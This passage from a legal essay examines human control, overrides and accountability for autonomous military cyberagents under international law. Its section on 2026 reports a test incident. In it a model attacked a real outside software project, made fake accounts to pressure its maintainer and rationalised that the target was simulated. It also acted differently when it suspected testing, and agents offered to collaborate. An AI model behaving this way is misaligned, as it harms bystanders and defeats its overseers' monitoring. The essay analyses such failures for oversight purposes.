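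Margulies would require a review only after an incident that plausibly broke international law. That keeps the workload manageable, but it may exclude near misses, such as when the software attacks the wrong State but that State's firewall blocks it. A near miss reveals the same fault in the software as a successful attack would, so Arcadia would do well to review near misses too.

### The flaws in 2026

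Margulies was writing about the machine learning of 2020. Models have improved greatly since then, but a recent case shows that they can still choose the wrong target and persist with it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), concerns a cybersecurity test that July in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unconnected with the test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

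According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a human maintainer refused the code and investigators found no real-world harm. They counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the number of affected Mythos 5 runs at nine out of 43. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and nobody had specifically told the model to leave outsiders alone. Ordinary users don't get this configuration, but a military cyberagent might well have something like it, since it has to reach outside networks and attack them.

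The model's reasoning resembled a mistaken attribution. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model had found the project by searching for words that matched the exercise's theme. When the researchers later asked whether the maintainer was real, it sometimes cited that match as evidence that the project was part of the exercise. All the clearly invalid justifications they catalogued supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Margulies attributes bias to skewed data and faulty inferences from it. In this case, the researchers suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, and more reconnaissance wouldn't necessarily correct that.

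Järviniemi and colleagues tested this fairly directly. They edited the summary of past work from which the model continued its task, then replayed the situation in a simulation. After 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Highly relevant information often changed nothing, which is almost the reverse of the brittleness in the stop-sign case, where an irrelevant detail changed the result. Yet after several edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. A State's cyberagent could therefore answer legal questions well in testing and still be dangerous.

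The incident also complicates coordination. UK AISI found that one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and that later agents used accounts it had left behind. Järviniemi and colleagues recount a separate incident involving Mythos 5, in which an Anthropic monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. A second system that relies on the first one's account of its target is a weak check, so it needs its own evidence about who owns the network.

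The replays are close to the counterfactual review Margulies proposed and show that such a review is now practical. Reviewers can establish which inputs change a model's behaviour and read the reasoning it writes down, but they can't be sure that this reasoning is faithful. Even Anthropic, which could examine the training, found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in its Mythos 5 incident.

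Newer models did better in some cases. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, though it usually stated that the results it saw were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to a real network. A State reviewing its own cyberagent would face the same uncertainty.

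## What humans must still do

People can control a cyberagent by setting it up beforehand, approving each action in advance, overriding it while it runs, or reviewing what it did afterwards. Margulies defines cyberagents in a way that rules out approving each action. His four precautions require people to act before and after an operation, by training the agent, gathering intelligence on rivals' networks, supplying patches and running independent reviews. They do not include a human power to stop the agent while it is acting, although in 2017 Margulies wanted such a power for autonomous weapons.

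### Dynamic diligence

Margulies set out the earlier standard, "dynamic diligence", in "Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable", a chapter of the *Research handbook on remote warfare* (ed. Jens David Ohlin, 2017). According to Hua's *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020), the weapon must be able to request human review in riskier settings, such as a city with civilians in it, and a human must be able to override its machine learning at any time.

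Margulies wrote that the law would not require a human to intervene "if an AWS [autonomous weapons system] could do the job as well or better". According to Hua, he gave two reasons. First, where a machine can react faster than its operators, waiting for approval might defeat the military objective, so approval wouldn't be feasible. Second, human input doesn't always protect civilians, because anger, fear and errors of reasoning distort people's choice of targets. Margulies regarded the effect of human input as "an empirical question".

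The request for review is the weaker half of the standard because it depends on the weapon detecting that a setting is risky. A drone can probably detect that it is over a city, but a cyberagent may not detect that the server it is about to disable also runs a hospital's records. The medical model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would not have flagged them for a doctor, because it did not identify them as difficult cases. A human can override the weapon even when the software misses the risk, but only if the human notices it.

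### From a human veto to software that watches software

In the 2020 article, Margulies assigns much of the monitoring to other software. Coordination, the precaution of having several methods check one another, will often include one or more systems that "keep watch on the primary agent". He mentions a human veto only in passing. He says that letting computers choose targets when humans have little or no ability to veto the choice in real time could lead to substantial violations of the rule against attacking civilians. He then argues that this concern is smaller, but still present, for cyber operations because they don't target people directly.

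That explains part of the difference between the two texts. The 2017 chapter was about lethal force in armed conflict, and a countermeasure that jams a ministry's website is unlikely to kill anyone. But the article also covers cyber operations that amount to force, and Margulies notes that attacks on hospitals or traffic systems could cause considerable bodily harm.

Speed explains more, since nobody can veto a response that is over in two seconds. But Margulies had already dealt with speed in 2017, when he dropped the requirement for prior approval in urgent cases and kept the override. Many cyber responses also last much longer than two seconds. If Arcadia's software starts flooding a ministry's servers with traffic, an officer may be too late to stop it within the first minute but could easily stop it before the sixth hour. Being able to stop it matters legally because a countermeasure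 has to end once the responsible State complies.

A stop command would fit the 2020 argument fairly well. Margulies requires feasible precautions, and an agent running on Arcadia's own servers could easily have a stop command. An agent planted in a rival's network is harder to equip, because a signal from home might reveal it, and a State could reasonably call the command infeasible there. Margulies gives no argument against an override where it is feasible, so its absence looks more like an omission than a change of mind, although his 2019 chapter, "The Other Side of Autonomous Weapons", had already discussed using AI to improve compliance with the law of armed conflict.

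### Supervisors who trust the machine

A human override does little good if automation bias, the tendency to exaggerate the accuracy of technology, keeps people from using it. Margulies cites work suggesting that people may check a machine's reading of a medical scan only cursorily because they believe the machine is virtually always right. The bias also makes it harder to take over in an emergency. In the Boeing 737 Max crashes, the pilots apparently struggled to stop relying on the software and regain control of the plane. There is evidence that the designers had paid too little attention to human habits and response times.

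Suppose, with invented numbers, that Arcadia's cyberagent starts 100 counter-attacks and is right about 99 of them. An officer who never intervenes will be right 99 per cent of the time. The officer is needed only in the remaining case, perhaps a strike on a third State, but has learned from the other 99 to leave the software alone.

Hua expects machine learning to make this worse. People know the software is sophisticated and can't follow its reasoning, so they may trust it even when it is obviously malfunctioning. An explanation from the software might not help much, because it would be incomplete and take time to read. It could also be wrong, and a hurried officer might accept invalid reasoning like that of Mythos 5.

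This is a fair argument for having a second program keep watch, since people get bored and defer to rank. But automation bias also affects the people who prepare and review a cyberagent. Margulies concedes that reviewers may assume the machine was right and probe less deeply than they should. They at least have more time than a duty officer and already suspect that something went wrong.

Hua's remedy is to test weapons with different human operators in each battlefield scenario, so that designers learn how people and software behave together. Arcadia could go further by inserting deliberate errors into its exercises to see how many its officers catch. If they catch almost none, the State shouldn't count their presence as a precaution.

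### Does the law require human judgement?

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University who helped write the Tallinn Manual, thinks the debate about human control focuses on the wrong question. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), he argues that Article 57 requires someone or something to complete an analysis before an attack, and that software satisfies the law if it can do this analysis as well as a person. He wants the standard to be the best possible application of the law, not just the best humans could manage.

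The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees, and reads the same rules as requiring "context-specific judgements" from the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks. According to Jensen, governments were also divided in 2019. Greece and Germany thought the law required some human control over the choice of targets. The United Kingdom said that direct human involvement in every detailed action might be neither practical nor desirable. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Jensen infers that no general prohibition exists, which seems right about the law at that time. This doesn't imply that any existing software can do the analysis, and he doesn't claim that it does.

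Jensen also borrows a case from the scholar Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot in bad weather can't see the target and releases the bomb relying on the briefing and the aircraft's systems. The pilot has gathered no intelligence and done no legal analysis, yet armed forces routinely attack this way. The case shows that the person who releases a weapon may contribute very little judgement. But a team that included a lawyer had already reviewed that particular target. The comparison fails on this most important point when a cyberagent picks a server that nobody has considered.

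Jensen still accepts one limit that resembles an override. Autonomous weapons, including cyber ones, must be able to cancel or suspend an attack when new evidence shows that it would be unlawful. That evidence may come from outside or from data the weapon collects, so a human need not give the order. But software that can't receive messages has to detect every relevant change itself.

States have agreed on little about autonomous weapons beyond a general principle. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), the parties to a United Nations convention on conventional weapons accepted in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, quote the principle, which covers "decisions on the use of lethal force". They add that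 the consensus stops there, because even supporters of "meaningful human control" disagree about its content. A State can also be responsible for software that nobody could have stopped, so retaining responsibility does not require an override. And because the principle concerns lethal force, it offers little guidance on jamming a website.

American policy on autonomous weapons may have loosened since then. The older definition referred to weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention "by a human operator". According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the new wording allows for an operator that isn't human. This is an inference from the changed definition and doesn't show that the Pentagon has decided to replace human supervisors with software.

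### When an override does harm

Hua goes further than Jensen and argues that the law may sometimes forbid a human override. She imagines a future weapon that plans to strike target X, which would cause ten civilian casualties. A supervisor sees what looks like a familiar pattern, misses how this case differs, and switches to target Y. In the example as printed, striking Y causes fewer than ten casualties, which would make the override a success. Hua presumably means that it causes more. On that reading, the duty to spare civilians would require the State to prevent the supervisor from overriding the weapon.

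The logic is sound if the machine really is better, but the example assumes that it is. Hua's evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found moves that people had not considered. Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, but there is no comparable score for proportionality, so a cyberagent's designers can't easily tell whether an odd-looking choice is brilliant or a mistake. Heller (2023) also expects autonomous weapons to comply with the law better than human soldiers one day. Even if that prediction is right, a State would need evidence about its own software before it removed the override.

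The supervisor in Hua's example also does more than stop the attack on X, because choosing Y starts another. A supervisor who could only stop the weapon could prevent the strike on X but could not order the one on Y. Stopping the weapon can still lead to deaths, for instance if the attacker's operation is cutting off power to Arcadian hospitals and the cyberagent was about to end it. But a power to halt software is much easier to defend than a power to redirect it, and the power to halt is probably the one that matters for a cyberagent operating in another country's networks.

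Writing about self-defence in 2026, Roscini argues that a human must be able to interrupt the system. This fits his doubt that programmers can translate necessity and proportionality into code. His position is also close to the one Margulies took in 2017, which would have allowed a weapon to act without approval as long as somebody could override it.

Alan Schuller, whose work Hua builds on, places human control earlier. Under his test, a State may use an autonomous weapon if it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with the law of armed conflict. Once the operator is satisfied of that, nobody has to supervise the weapon before it uses lethal force. Programming alone can provide the control, and designers can also restrict what the weapon can physically do. Hua would add a duty to make compliance as likely as feasible, so a weapon that meets Schuller's test would still be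 unlawful if its user could feasibly make it safer.

Schuller's standard suits cyber operations because it doesn't rely on a human who is too slow, and it makes the lawfulness of the whole operation depend on testing. A State whose cyberagent strayed as often as Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute's test could hardly call its compliance reasonably predictable. Better results might still mislead if the software behaved differently when it picked up signs of a test. Schuller's standard works best together with Roscini's, since an override gives some protection if the prediction is wrong.

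### The cyberagent as a subordinate

Someone must also answer for what the software does. Under the law of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or repress them. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) treat a cyber weapon as a commander's subordinate and think the same rule can cover it, because it too operates within a system of command. Hua notes that Margulies's earlier idea of dynamic diligence also began as a form of superior responsibility, with the weapon in the subordinate's place.

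A commander must see that the weapon has been tested, works within limits of time and space, can recognise protected targets and is under real-time supervision. The commander must also understand the weapon well enough to intervene, and must scrutinise what it reports rather than assume it is reliable, to counter automation bias. If a design flaw in the weapon results in a crime, the commander must have the flaw fixed or withdraw the weapon. Buchan (2026) has since argued that legal reviews of new weapons should also help commanders learn how to use AI lawfully.

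Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a commander who can't reach a weapon inside a closed network may have to warn the other side that it is there. For the software that Margulies wants Arcadia to plant in a rival's network, this would mean revealing its presence to prevent the crime. Few commanders would do so willingly, which is a good reason to decide, before planting the software, how to stop it.

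Under this theory, liability depends on effective control, so a commander who can't supervise a very fast or isolated weapon may escape liability. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon they can't control, can't reliably predict or haven't tested. That closes much of the gap by moving the fault back to the decision to deploy. It helps less when that decision is years old, because international tribunals have held that commanders answer only for crimes committed while they were in command, and dormant software could easily outlast the command of the officer who planted it. Buchan and Tsagourias would at least require a successor who learns of past crimes to reassess, reprogram or retire the weapon.

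Command responsibility also applies only to international crimes, such as war crimes. If Arcadia's cyberagent wrongly jams a third State's banks in peacetime, Arcadia has probably broken international law, but the officer in charge has committed no war crime. Unless Arcadia's own law punishes that officer, Margulies's review after the event may be the only time anyone has to explain why the software was running.
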